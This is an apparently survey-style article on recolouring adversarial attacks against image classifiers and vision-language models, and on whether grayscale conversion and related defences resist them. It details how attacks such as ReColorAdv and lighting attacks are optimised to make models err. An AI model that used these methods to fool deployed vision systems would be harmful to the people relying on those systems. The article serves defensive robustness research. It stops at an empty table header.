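# Grayscale inputs, colour correction and colour-equivariant networks as defences against recolouring attacks

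## Recolouring attacks and the idea of taking colour away

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". A recolouring attack changes a picture's colours, but not its edges or objects, so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person still recognises the object. For example, a red car might become a slightly different red, or perhaps green. The recoloured picture is a kind of adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a model err.

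Recolouring attacks work because classifiers rely on colour, sometimes heavily. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) measures this for CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches pictures to written descriptions. A CLIP model chose the right name for 81.0% of ordinary photographs of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable, but for only 51.3% of photographs of the same kinds in unusual colours, such as a yellow eggplant. The photographs came from web searches, not from an attacker. A search for "purple lemon" probably also turns up more pictures that are odd in other ways than a search for "lemon" does, so colour may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains a good part of it.

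One family of defences removes colour from the information the classifier uses, or fixes in advance how the network responds when colours change. How well these defences can work depends on how a computer represents colour and which colour changes the attacker is allowed to make.

### How a computer describes colour

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB), which usually run from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), and three equal numbers make a shade of grey.

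RGB suits screens, but it has no single number for brightness or for what people usually call colour. Hue-saturation-value (HSV) describes the same pixel with three different numbers. Hue is the position on the colour circle, which runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Moving the hue of a brick-red pixel, (200, 50, 50), a third of the way round the circle gives (50, 200, 50), a green with the same saturation and value.

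Luma-chroma spaces split colour differently. Luma is a weighted sum of the channels that approximates how bright a pixel looks; a common formula takes 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. The other two numbers, called chroma, represent hue and colourfulness together. Value and luma are easy to confuse because both get called "brightness". The red and green pixels above share a value of 200, but their lumas are about 95 and 138. An attack that holds value fixed can therefore still change a grayscale copy of the picture.

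The luma weights also show why equal steps in RGB do not look equally large. Adding 50 to the green channel raises luma by about 29, while adding 50 to the blue channel raises it by less than 6, although the distance in RGB is the same. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, describe the link between RGB distance and perceived difference as weak. They prefer CIELUV, a luma-chroma space with coordinates L for brightness and U and V for chroma. Straight-line distance in CIELUV roughly matches the difference people perceive, so an attacker who wants a large effect on the model for a small visible change has good reason to measure changes in that space.

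### Accuracy, attackers and symmetry

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has made the most damaging change it can find within the rules. If a model classifies 92 of 100 images correctly and the attacker can make it misclassify 89 of those 92, its clean accuracy is 92% and its robust accuracy is 3%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better search might find successful changes that the attacker missed.

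A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how each input number should change to increase the error fastest. Anyone attacking a model with freely downloadable weights has this access. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the answers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the attack through it. For instance, if a model first converts pictures to grayscale, an adaptive attacker computes gradients through the conversion and so concentrates on changing brightness.

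Most work on adversarial examples concerns Lp-bounded perturbations, which are small changes made separately to each pixel value, with a cap on the total or largest change. A typical limit lets each colour channel of each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and train it to label the attacked images correctly.

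A model is invariant to a transformation of its input if its output stays the same. For example, a classifier is invariant to hue shifts if it gives identical scores to a picture of a red car and to a hue-shifted copy in which the car is green. A model is equivariant to a transformation if its features change in a known, corresponding way. An ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to movement because, except near the edges of the picture, moving an object three pixels to the right moves its trace in the feature map by the same amount.

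### One shift for the whole picture

The simplest recolouring attack has two parameters. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) convert a picture to HSV, add one number to the hue and another to the saturation of every pixel, leave the value channel unchanged and convert the picture back. They argue that this is fair to the classifier because, according to psychology, people name objects by shape more than by colour, and a good classifier should too.

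The search uses no gradients. On each trial, the attacker draws a random hue shift from the full circle and a random saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and slowly widens. The search stops at the first pair that makes the model err, or after 1,000 trials. The widening range favours images whose saturation has changed little. Although the shifts are random, the attack is aimed at the model, because the attacker keeps trying shifts until one works.

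Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. The accuracy of VGG16, a common convolutional network, fell from 93.6% on clean images to 5.7% under the attack. For more than 14% of the pictures, the first random hue shift was enough to cause a misclassification.

Adversarial training against Lp-bounded changes gave almost no protection, with accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4% under the attack. Training on randomly colour-shifted pictures did much better, with 89.9% clean accuracy and 69.1% under the attack. This result is an important baseline for every design that builds colour resistance into the network, because adding shifted pictures to the training data requires no new architecture. Hosseini and Poovendran cautioned that a network trained this way is likely to remain vulnerable to other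 kinds of semantic change.

A newer test gives a similar result for adversarial training, though it uses fixed shifts and no attacker. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares nine models while rotating the hue of whole pictures in steps of 36 degrees, and the adversarially trained model loses the most accuracy. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes the network rely less on fine texture and may make it rely more on the colour cues that remain. This is plausible, but the hue test does not separate this effect from other possible causes.

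### ReColorAdv, step by step

A large hue shift produces green skies and purple grass. Laidlaw and Feizi, at the University of Maryland, criticised this and built ReColorAdv, an attack that has far more freedom in which colours it changes but is limited to much smaller changes.

The attacker chooses a single function f from colours to colours and applies it to every pixel, so a picture (x₁, …, xₙ) becomes (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). Two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, wherever they are in the picture. Boundaries and shading tend to survive, so people tolerate a larger change of this kind than they would if noise were added to each pixel separately. The 2018 attack is the special case where f adds one constant to hue and another to saturation.

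ReColorAdv stores f as a table so that a computer can optimise it. It lays a lattice of points over colour space and records the colour that f returns at each point. The CIELUV version uses 16 points along L and 32 along each of U and V. Any other colour lies inside a small box with eight lattice points at its corners. Trilinear interpolation maps it to a weighted average of the eight stored colours, with more weight on the nearer corners. The recoloured picture then varies continuously with the numbers in the table, and the attacker can compute gradients with respect to them.

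This table has 16,384 entries, while a CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels. On pictures that small, requiring a single function constrains the attack less than it might seem, because pixels of clearly different colours can change almost independently. Two further rules are largely responsible for keeping the result natural.

The first is a cap on how far any colour may move along each axis. In RGB the cap is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about 25 of 255 steps and about three times the usual limit when pixels are changed separately. In CIELUV it is 0.06 on each rescaled axis. By the paper's scaling, that is 6 units of L and 12 units of U and V, though its appendix gives 3 for U and V. The discrepancy matters for estimating how much of the attack's strength lies in chroma, which a grayscale model discards.

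The second rule is a smoothness penalty, which makes similar colours move in similar directions: if greens become lighter, yellow-greens should as well. With both rules in place, the attacker looks for the function f that, within the cap, minimises

A(f) + λ · S(f)

where

A(f) = max(0, z(y) − the largest z(i) with i ≠ y)

S(f) = the sum of ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖ over neighbouring lattice points g and h.

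Here z(i) is the score the network gives to label i for the recoloured picture, and y is the correct label. A(f) is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label, and it reaches zero once some wrong label scores as high as the correct one. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which is the form for an attacker who wants one particular label y.) S(f) adds up how differently neighbouring colours move. The constant λ, set to 0.05, controls the balance between fooling the network and keeping the recolouring smooth.

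The attacker optimises the stored colours by projected gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the objective, adjusts the colours to lower the objective, and clips any that have moved past the cap. In their evaluation, Laidlaw and Feizi ran 300 steps for each picture and kept the result from the step with the lowest loss.

Laidlaw and Feizi mainly attacked a ResNet-32, a convolutional network of modest size, trained on CIFAR-10 with no defence. Its clean accuracy was 92.2%. Under the white-box attack it fell to 5.9% when the attacker worked in RGB and to 3.0% in CIELUV. With 100 steps instead of 300, the CIELUV figure was 4.4%, so measured robust accuracy depends partly on how many steps the attacker takes. Linking the three coordinates also makes the attack stronger. When they gave each CIELUV coordinate a separate function, so that the change in U could not depend on L or V,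 accuracy at 100 steps was 8.4%.

Adversarial training against separate pixel changes helps more against ReColorAdv than it did against the 2018 attack. A ResNet-32 that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on changes of up to 8/255 had 84.8% accuracy on clean images and 50.6% under the CIELUV attack. The networks and attacks differ between the two papers, but the cap on ReColorAdv's colour changes is a likely reason. Its modest changes partly overlap with those used in training, unlike a half-turn of the colour circle.

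### Recolouring attacks since 2019

Some later attacks still apply one rule to the whole picture. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes one of these, Adversarial Colour Enhancement, which optimises a piecewise-linear colour filter like those in photo-editing software and penalises settings far from the one that leaves the picture unchanged. The filter has far fewer parameters than ReColorAdv's table.

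*Adversarial Color Film* (2022) extends the idea to physical attacks, using sheets of coloured film. One of its digital tests applied 27 fixed film colours to 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Magenta did the most damage, cutting a ResNet-50's accuracy from about 86% to 49.3%. The test did not optimise the film for each picture, so an attacker who could choose the film freely would do at least as well.

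Other attacks treat each region of a picture differently. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents cAdv, which steers a network that colours black-and-white photographs. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours walls and curtains freely, but does not recolour people and keeps sky, water and plants within natural colour ranges. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) draws each region's colours from realistic distributions. GLoFool (Agarla, 2024) starts by enhancing the whole picture, then widens its search.

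*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these attacks on one model, an ImageNet ResNet-50 adversarially trained against small pixel changes. Of 2,966 pictures that the model classified correctly, the 2018 hue and saturation shift fooled it on 14.2%, cAdv on 30.8% and Natural Color Fool on 92.2%. The rate for the hue and saturation shift is far lower than in the CIFAR-10 results. Larger pictures, different classes and a hand-picked test set could all contribute, and the study does not separate their effects. The difference suggests that CIFAR-10 results for hue shifts should be checked before they are applied to other data.

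Fazlija and colleagues also asked people to rate each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged between 0.9 and 1.0 in these three experiments, while the hue and saturation shift averaged −1.1 and the other two attacks about −1.7. They formally define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions: people still give the picture its original label, the model does not, and people rate it about as real as an untouched one. All three colour attacks fail the last condition. A recolouring attack in the sense used here has to meet only the first two, which is a sensible standard for many purposes because nobody would notice an odd tint in a system that runs without human supervision.

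Since 2025 much of the new work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them, and from recolouring pictures to changing their lighting. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) optimises the lighting of a scene. In *Light as Deception* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues present LightD, which uses ChatGPT to suggest plausible lighting colours, feeds them to a relighting model and then refines the result by gradient steps. They also adapted older attacks to the new targets. The question-answering accuracy of BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, was 86.5% on clean pictures, 58.3% under LightD and 61.2% under the 2018 hue and saturation shift. On a second question set with BLIP's successor, BLIP-2, the 2018 attack was stronger than LightD. LightD's pictures looked more natural in most of these comparisons, but it did not do much more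 damage than the older attack.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, reduce the change to one translucent triangle of coloured light. Nine numbers describe the triangle (position, size, colour and three angles), and a genetic algorithm searches for the most damaging combination. On 300 photographs, the accuracy of the largest original CLIP architecture, ViT-L/14, fell from 93% to 11%; the 2025 lighting attack had left it at 51%. The triangle adds edges as well as colour, so this is a borderline case of recolouring. Both this study and LightD tested open models that are some years old, so the figures provide little direct evidence about the commercial systems of late 2026.

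### A change that never reaches the network

A change that is removed before the image reaches the network cannot alter the network's answer. If a classifier consists of a fixed first step P and a network h that receives only the output of P, and a recolouring T satisfies P(T(x)) = P(x), then h(P(T(x))) = h(P(x)) whatever the weights of h. This guarantee, which adversarial training does not provide, holds even if the attacker has white-box access and knows the defence, as long as they use only changes of type T.

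The 2018 attack leaves every pixel's value channel unchanged, so a classifier that reads only that channel returns the same label in all 1,000 trials, apart from rounding errors. A classifier that reads luma has no such guarantee, because the attack can turn the red pixel of luma 95 into a green one of luma 138. ReColorAdv is even harder to block because it can change brightness as well as chroma, and Laidlaw and Feizi judged that grayscale conversion was not a viable defence against it.

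Whatever P discards is also lost from unattacked images, so two fruits that differ only in colour become indistinguishable.

Four designs apply this reasoning. Grayscale conversion keeps the luma of each pixel and discards the chroma before the network receives the picture. Colour-cast correction estimates the colour of the light in the scene and compensates for it, which largely removes a tint over the whole picture but keeps the differences between objects. Colour-invariant features replace raw colours with quantities that stay the same when the light changes in colour or strength, such as certain ratios between neighbouring pixels. Colour-equivariant convolutional networks keep the colour but compute every feature once for each of a fixed set of hue shifts. Shifting the input by one of these only reorders the copies, so their maximum or average stays the same.

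## Converting images to grayscale

Grayscale conversion, the simplest of the four designs, passes on only the luma of each pixel:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) gives this formula as the one in the Python Imaging Library, a widely used software package. The study used the conversion as an attack, on the theory that gray copies might confuse commercial image-recognition services. Gray copies can confuse a network trained on colour photographs, so a defender can either train a new network on gray pictures, which takes time and data, or copy the gray value into all three channels of an existing colour network, which takes almost no setup but can reduce accuracy considerably. In *The Shape of Events*, an adversarially trained ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 49.5% on gray copies, without any attack.

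### What the conversion removes

If an attacker adds r, g and b to a pixel's red, green and blue channels, its gray value, or luma, changes by 0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b. When this sum is zero, the gray value and the network's answer stay the same. The changes that satisfy this condition form a plane, so grayscale conversion cancels changes in two of the three dimensions of colour.

Some of these changes are large. A mid-gray, (128, 128, 128), and a strong pink, (200, 91, 128), both have a luma of 128. An attacker could paint a gray wall pink in this way and a grayscale classifier would receive the same picture as before. The guarantee works pixel by pixel, so it also covers an attacker who recolours the wall and leaves an equally gray road alone, as long as every pixel keeps its luma. (Rounding colours to whole numbers can still move a pixel by one gray level.)

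Grayscale conversion cancels some colour changes, but not hue shifts. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), has a luma of 76, pure green, (0, 255, 0), has 150, yellow has 226 and blue has 29, so rotating the hue of a fully saturated pixel through the whole colour circle moves its luma across most of the gray scale.

A hue shift can even reverse the contrast between two objects. In grayscale, a red ball on a blue mat has a value of 76 and the mat has a value of 29, so the ball is lighter. Suppose the attacker shifts every hue by a third of the hue circle, so that red becomes blue and blue becomes green. The ball is now darker, with a value of 29, while the mat has a value of 150.

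The 2018 hue and saturation attack can also change luma by changing saturation. It holds the largest channel of each pixel fixed, so lowering the saturation raises the other two. Removing all saturation turns the brick red (200, 50, 50) into (200, 200, 200) and raises its luma from 95 to 200. After grayscale conversion, the image resembles a black-and-white photograph taken through a coloured filter, with the same shapes in different tones.

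### An edge where there was none

ReColorAdv can target particular colours. Suppose a picture has a red region, (200, 50, 50), bordering a green one, (50, 126, 50). Their lumas are 94.9 and 94.6, so both regions become gray 95 and the border disappears from the grayscale copy.

The RGB version of ReColorAdv may move each channel by about 25 steps. An attacker could choose a colour function that lightens reds by 25 in every channel and darkens greens by 25. The red becomes (225, 75, 75) and the green becomes (25, 101, 25). A person sees a slightly lighter red next to a slightly darker green. In grayscale, the two regions now have values of 120 and 70, so the network receives an edge 50 levels high where the clean picture was uniform. The attacker can also erase an edge between two regions of different colours that start at 120 and 70 by bringing both to 95.

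The smoothness penalty does not prevent this. The RGB version stores its colour function on a lattice with 25 points along each axis, spaced about 11 levels apart. The red and the green in the example are about 14 lattice steps apart along the red axis and 7 along the green axis. The function can therefore go from +25 to −25 by changing only two or three levels at each lattice step.

The example works because the attacker can decide how to change each pixel based on its colour, which the defence discards before the image reaches the network. If the original photograph were gray, every pixel at 95 would have to move to the same new value, and ReColorAdv could only adjust brightness and contrast. In a colour photograph, many colours share the gray value 95, and one function of colour can lighten some of them and darken others.

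The attacker can also use the whole colour cap to change brightness. The luma weights add up to 1, so shifting all three channels by 25 shifts the gray value by 25. The CIELUV version may change L by 6 out of 100, or about 15 gray levels for a mid-gray pixel. L also differs from luma. Pure red has the same L as a gray of about 127 but a luma of 76, so even a change that holds L fixed can alter the gray value of a vivid colour.

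The conversion also does not make the search harder for a white-box attacker. It is a weighted sum, so the gradient for each colour channel is the gradient for the gray value multiplied by that channel's weight, which is 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. Because green has the largest weight, changing it is the most efficient way to change a pixel's gray value.

### ReColorAdv against grayscale networks

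Laidlaw and Feizi tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32 networks that first convert every picture to grayscale. They trained one network normally. For another, they took a trained network and continued training it against the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv for 50 passes through the data, with half of each batch clean and half attacked. The attacks ran for 100 steps during training and 300 in the test. For all the results under attack below, they optimised the attacks against the network being tested, rather than using fixed or random colour shifts.

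| Network | Clean accuracy | Under RGB ReColorAdv | Under CIELUV ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ordinary training | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Grayscale, ordinary training | 88.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Colour, adversarial training | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% |
| Grayscale, adversarial training | 85.8% | 40.8% | 38.9% |

With ordinary training, converting images to grayscale lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points and gives almost no protection. Accuracy is 1.1 points higher than with colour under the CIELUV attack and 0.6 points lower under the RGB attack. Clean accuracy for the same kinds of network differs by 0.3 points between two of the paper's tables, so differences this small deserve little weight. The advantage under CIELUV may be real, since it also appears when the attack runs for only 100 steps (6.0% for grayscale against 4.4% for colour), but a classifier that gets 96% of pictures wrong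 under attack is of no practical use.

This result also suggests that ReColorAdv can fool networks without adversarial training by changing brightness alone. Grayscale conversion removes the two chroma dimensions and leaves the attacker only brightness, yet the attack still succeeds on about 95% of the pictures that the grayscale network had classified correctly.

With adversarial training, the grayscale network is clearly worse than the colour network. Its accuracy under the CIELUV attack is 38.9%, against 45.8%. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of this gap, because the colour network still gets 52% of its originally correct images right under attack, and the grayscale network only 45%. Under the RGB attack these shares are nearly equal, at 49% and 48%, so lower clean accuracy explains most of the accuracy gap.

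The gap is likely larger because ReColorAdv can shift colours only slightly. A green frog stays greenish, so a network trained against the attack can still use its colour as evidence. Converting the image to grayscale removes that evidence completely, while the attack can only weaken it. Laidlaw and Feizi did not test this explanation.

They also report that grayscale conversion lowers robustness to almost all the attacks they tried. This best fits the two adversarially trained networks. For example, under an attack that changes each pixel separately by up to 8/255, the colour network had 5.7% accuracy and the grayscale one 4.2%. The two networks with ordinary training both had zero accuracy under that attack, so it can't show whether grayscale conversion made them less robust.

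Combining attacks lowers accuracy further. The paper includes a short proof, which applies directly to gray pictures, that a combination can reach pictures neither attack reaches alone. For example, one attack might darken or lighten the whole picture by up to 10%, while another changes each pixel separately by up to 8 levels. If two pixels have gray values of 100 and 200, darkening by 10% gives 90 and 180, and adding 8 to the first gives 98 and 180. Separate changes alone could not take 200 down to 180, and darkening alone could not produce both values, because it would have to scale the first pixel by 0.98 and the second by 0.90. When Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with separate pixel changes, accuracy fell to 0.9% for the adversarially trained colour network and 0.5% for the grayscale one.

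In the same tests, a colour network trained with a different method, TRADES, did much better. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training designed for small, separate pixel changes. The network had 84.4% clean accuracy, 81.3% under the RGB attack and 59.2% under the CIELUV attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because this network appears to have been larger, and the paper does not include a grayscale network trained with TRADES. Still, a defender has little reason to start with grayscale based on these figures.

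The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one small architecture and one set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. A single colour function might constrain the attack more on larger photographs, where many pixels share a colour, and grayscale might do somewhat better or worse there.

It may still be the only published test of grayscale networks under an optimised recolouring attack. Later papers on colour attacks tend not to address the question. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) optimises the colour of a light so that printed photographs pass face anti-spoofing, the check that a camera has a live face in front of it. The study tests ten existing defences, but not plain grayscale conversion.

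The attack that Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) present in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* changes only chroma, so converting images to grayscale should cancel it. They discuss this defence and report how much the conversion reduces performance on clean images, but they don't attack a grayscale network. They also suggest that an attacker could counter the defence by adding small changes in brightness.

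### A generator that switches from colour to shape

The closest thing to a later test is *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which alters test pictures with VQGAN, a neural network that generates images. At each of up to 50 steps, the system uses the tested classifier's gradient to make the picture harder for that classifier to recognise. Three large vision models, one of them CLIP, vote on whether the picture still shows the original object, and the system stops before they vote that it does not. This attack is optimised, but it can change texture and shape as well as colour.

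Zhang and colleagues noticed that the system often shifted a picture's colours a great deal. A grayscale network should cope well with that, so they trained a ResNet on grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures and ran the system against it. Their score is accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of clean accuracy. The colour network scored 57.79 and the grayscale network 44.76, which correspond to accuracies of about 55% and 42% on the altered pictures. Their clean accuracies were close, at 95.4% and 93.5%.

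In the example pictures, the system changed colours less and shapes more when attacking the grayscale network, which suggests that removing colour pushed the search towards more damaging changes. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the score for an ordinary colour ResNet varies between about 52 and 58 across the paper's tables, but 13 points is well above that variation.

They also tested each network on the pictures made to fool the other. The grayscale network scored 66.06 on pictures made to fool the colour network, 8 points better than the colour network itself, but the colour network did just as well on pictures made to fool the grayscale network, scoring 67.48. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave pictures made to fool one colour ResNet to seven other colour architectures, which scored between 64 and 71. The apparent benefit of grayscale is about what any network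 gains when the pictures were made to fool a different one.

### Grayscale as a filter against pixel noise

A 2026 study placed a grayscale filter in front of existing models and left their weights unchanged. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, worked mainly with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that many systems use as a ready-made component. Their attacks were Lp-bounded, with a cap of 3/255 on each channel, and they computed them against the model without the grayscale filter. The results therefore do not test recolouring, and they do not test an attacker who adapts to grayscale. (The study does include an adaptive attack, but only for its own proposed defence, which reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.)

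The filter barely reduced classification accuracy on clean photographs, from 94.89% to 94.36%, but it gave almost no protection under attack. Accuracy was 6.55% under projected gradient descent, 1.31% under a version with momentum, and 1.97% under an attack designed to survive image processing, compared with 0.00%, 0.00% and 0.39% without the filter. With a simple blur instead, accuracy under the three attacks was 88.60%, 86.24% and 69.72%, though clean accuracy fell to 90.83%.

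The filter does so little partly because changes to the colour channels also change the gray value. An attack of this kind typically pushes each channel of a pixel up or down by the full 3 steps. The gray value also moves by 3 if all three channels move the same way, but by only about 0.5 if green moves against the other two. With random directions the average is about 1.8, so more than half of the disturbance survives even when the attacker makes no effort to preserve it. An attacker who knew about the filter would push all three channels the same way and preserve the full disturbance.

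The filter helped more with PaliGemma, a vision-language model. Belousov and colleagues attacked the component that processes the picture, then measured the model's accuracy on questions about it. On questions whose answer is a number, grayscale raised accuracy under the three attacks from 50.3%, 48.8% and 32.4% to 61.4%, 57.7% and 42.1%, and lowered clean accuracy from 72.7% to 68.0%. On open questions with other kinds of answer, it raised accuracy under attack by between 1.5 and 5 points but lowered clean accuracy from 77.1% to 64.4%, presumably because many of these questions ask about colour. These attacks, too, took no account of the filter, so the gains would probably be smaller against an attacker who knew about it.

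### When colour carries no information

Ballot scanning looks like a good case for grayscale, because the colour of a filled-in bubble doesn't indicate whether the voter marked it. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) trained classifiers on gray and colour scans of ballot bubbles and attacked them with Lp-bounded changes. They report that, with one exception, the colour models were about as robust as the gray models or less robust against changes of up to 32/255. They attribute this to the three colour channels, which give the attacker more numbers to change.

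This is a reasonable argument for separate pixel changes, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The appendix lists only four architectures with both gray and colour versions. One of them, ResNet-20, is the exception. Its gray version had a robust accuracy of zero even at 4/255, so the colour version could not have done worse. The gray version of Twins, a vision transformer, had 1.1% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255, which leaves almost no room for a colour model to be less robust. Only a linear classifier and a small convolutional network allow a useful comparison, and the paper describes the difference without giving the colour models' figures.

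Under the stronger version of the attack at 8/255, the gray models' robust accuracy was 100% for two architectures, 82% for another, 50% for the linear classifier and zero for the remaining two. All six used gray pictures from the same dataset, so architecture mattered a great deal. None of these attacks recoloured the images, and a black mark on white paper has little colour for a recolouring attack to exploit.

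### Mixing gray pictures into training

Some researchers use grayscale without giving up colour. In person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person on different cameras, clothing colour is useful evidence that a gray-only network could not use. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*, turn random patches of training pictures, or whole pictures, gray so that the network learns to depend less on colour. They report that accuracy improved and attacks became much less effective. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (2021) proposes a related defence that randomly combines channels from colour, gray and sketch versions of a picture.

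Training of this kind can reduce a network's dependence on colour, but it does not give the same guarantee as a gray-only input. The network still receives colour after training, so a change that preserves every pixel's luma can still alter its output.

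## How much accuracy is lost without colour

Removing colour lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks, because the classifier must recognise pictures from brightness alone. Researchers measure this loss in two ways, and the results can differ by more than 20 points on the same dataset. Some train a network on colour photographs and test it on grayscale ones. Others train one network on colour pictures and another on grayscale ones, then compare their accuracy.

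A network trained on colour pictures makes extra errors on gray ones, partly because gray pictures lack colour information and partly because they differ from its training data. Training on gray pictures removes the second cause, so any remaining loss of accuracy is a better estimate of what colour contributes.

### Gray pictures in a colour-trained network

*The Shape of Events* tests several differently trained versions of ResNet-34, a mid-sized convolutional network, on grayscale copies of the ImageNet validation images. Some versions were trained partly to copy the outputs of another network, called a teacher. One teacher was trained on grayscale images, and another on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness.

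| Training | Accuracy on colour pictures | Accuracy on gray pictures | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.90% | 62.45% | 11.45 |
| Adversarial | 66.02% | 49.50% | 16.52 |
| With random noise | 74.35% | 63.32% | 11.03 |
| With pictures in altered textures | 72.18% | 62.53% | 9.65 |
| With a colour-trained teacher | 74.72% | 62.97% | 11.75 |
| With a gray-trained teacher | 74.60% | 69.51% | 5.09 |
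| With an event-camera teacher | 69.70% | 64.64% | 5.06 |

The adversarially trained network loses the most accuracy without colour, so adding a gray filter to a model that already has this defence is a particularly bad idea. Training on altered textures, which pushes a network towards recognising shapes, barely reduces the drop in accuracy. Apparently a network can rely more on shape than on texture and still depend on colour.

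The gray-trained teacher cuts the accuracy loss by more than half, and the student also does slightly better than the ordinary network on colour pictures. The student apparently also received gray copies while learning from this teacher, so much of the gain may come from familiarity with gray pictures. A network of this size can still correctly classify at least 69.5% of the pictures without colour, so more than half of the ordinary network's 11-point loss comes from its training rather than from missing information.

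The size of the loss is a poor measure on its own. A student that learned only from the event-camera teacher, without the correct labels, lost less than one point of accuracy, from 53.50% to 52.58%, but was still about 10 points less accurate on gray pictures than the ordinary network.

Older networks may have depended on colour even more. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) reports a preliminary test on part of ImageNet in which the accuracy of VGG-M, an early convolutional network, fell from 72.5% to 48.9% on gray copies of the images. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the 2026 study used different test images.

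Aydin and colleagues, who proposed the chroma-only attack, report that converting pictures to grayscale reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on NIPS2017, a set of photographs from a competition on adversarial attacks. They argue that this loss may make the conversion counterproductive.

That seems too pessimistic if the threat is chroma-only attacks. The strongest version of their attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of the pictures they attacked, which excluded 1,467 of the 10,000 test pictures for not being colourful enough. Grayscale conversion cancels such an attack, so the defended network should keep its 86.3% accuracy. That protection is worth losing 7 points of accuracy, but not if the attacker can use ReColorAdv.

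Broad labels make the loss smaller. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), which used 16 broad categories, three networks lost an average of 4.81% in accuracy on gray pictures. People lost 1.88%, which was not statistically significant. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports very small losses for 76 pretrained networks, but only after dropping 12 that scored below 50% on gray, low-contrast pictures, including three that were adversarially trained. This selection probably makes the average network look less dependent on colour than it is.

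### Questions about a picture

For models that answer questions about images, the loss depends on the question. In Belousov and colleagues' test of PaliGemma, switching to grayscale images lowered clean accuracy by 12.7 points on open questions but by only 2.8 points on yes/no questions (from 95.9% to 93.1%). Yes/no questions can also be about colour, but a model that guesses will often be right.

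Accuracy on grayscale images is awkward to score because, as *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) points out, the stored answers still describe the colour picture. When a question asks for the colour of an apple in a gray photograph, the stored answer is "red", although a strictly correct answer would be a shade of gray or a refusal. A model that associates apples with red gets full marks without any evidence of the colour from the picture.

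Such guesses have some basis in what the models learn. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read an object's usual colour from the internal features of five vision models. On gray pictures, the classifiers for all five models were significantly more accurate than always naming the most common colour, which is right 13.98% of the time, but less accurate than on colour pictures. This information helps only with objects that have a usual colour, such as bananas, and not with shirts, which come in many colours.

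The original answers are the right ones for testing grayscale as a defence, because the user supplies a colour picture and wants to know its real colours. The 12.7-point loss on open questions is therefore real, and lucky guesses may make it look smaller than it is. A defender might want to relabel the questions for a test of general robustness.

*ColorBench* (2025), a test of how vision-language models use colour, includes illusions and cases of mimicry in which colour can mislead the model. Converting those images to grayscale can raise accuracy.

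### Training on gray pictures from the start

Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, trained ResNets on colour and gray versions of six datasets. The table gives their error rates with standard deviations. For comparison, the last column shows how many points of accuracy a colour-trained network loses when it receives gray pictures. The CIFAR-10 figures in that column come from Aydin and colleagues, and the rest come from Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, who trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

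| Dataset | Error, trained on colour | Error, trained on gray | Loss of a colour-trained network on gray pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
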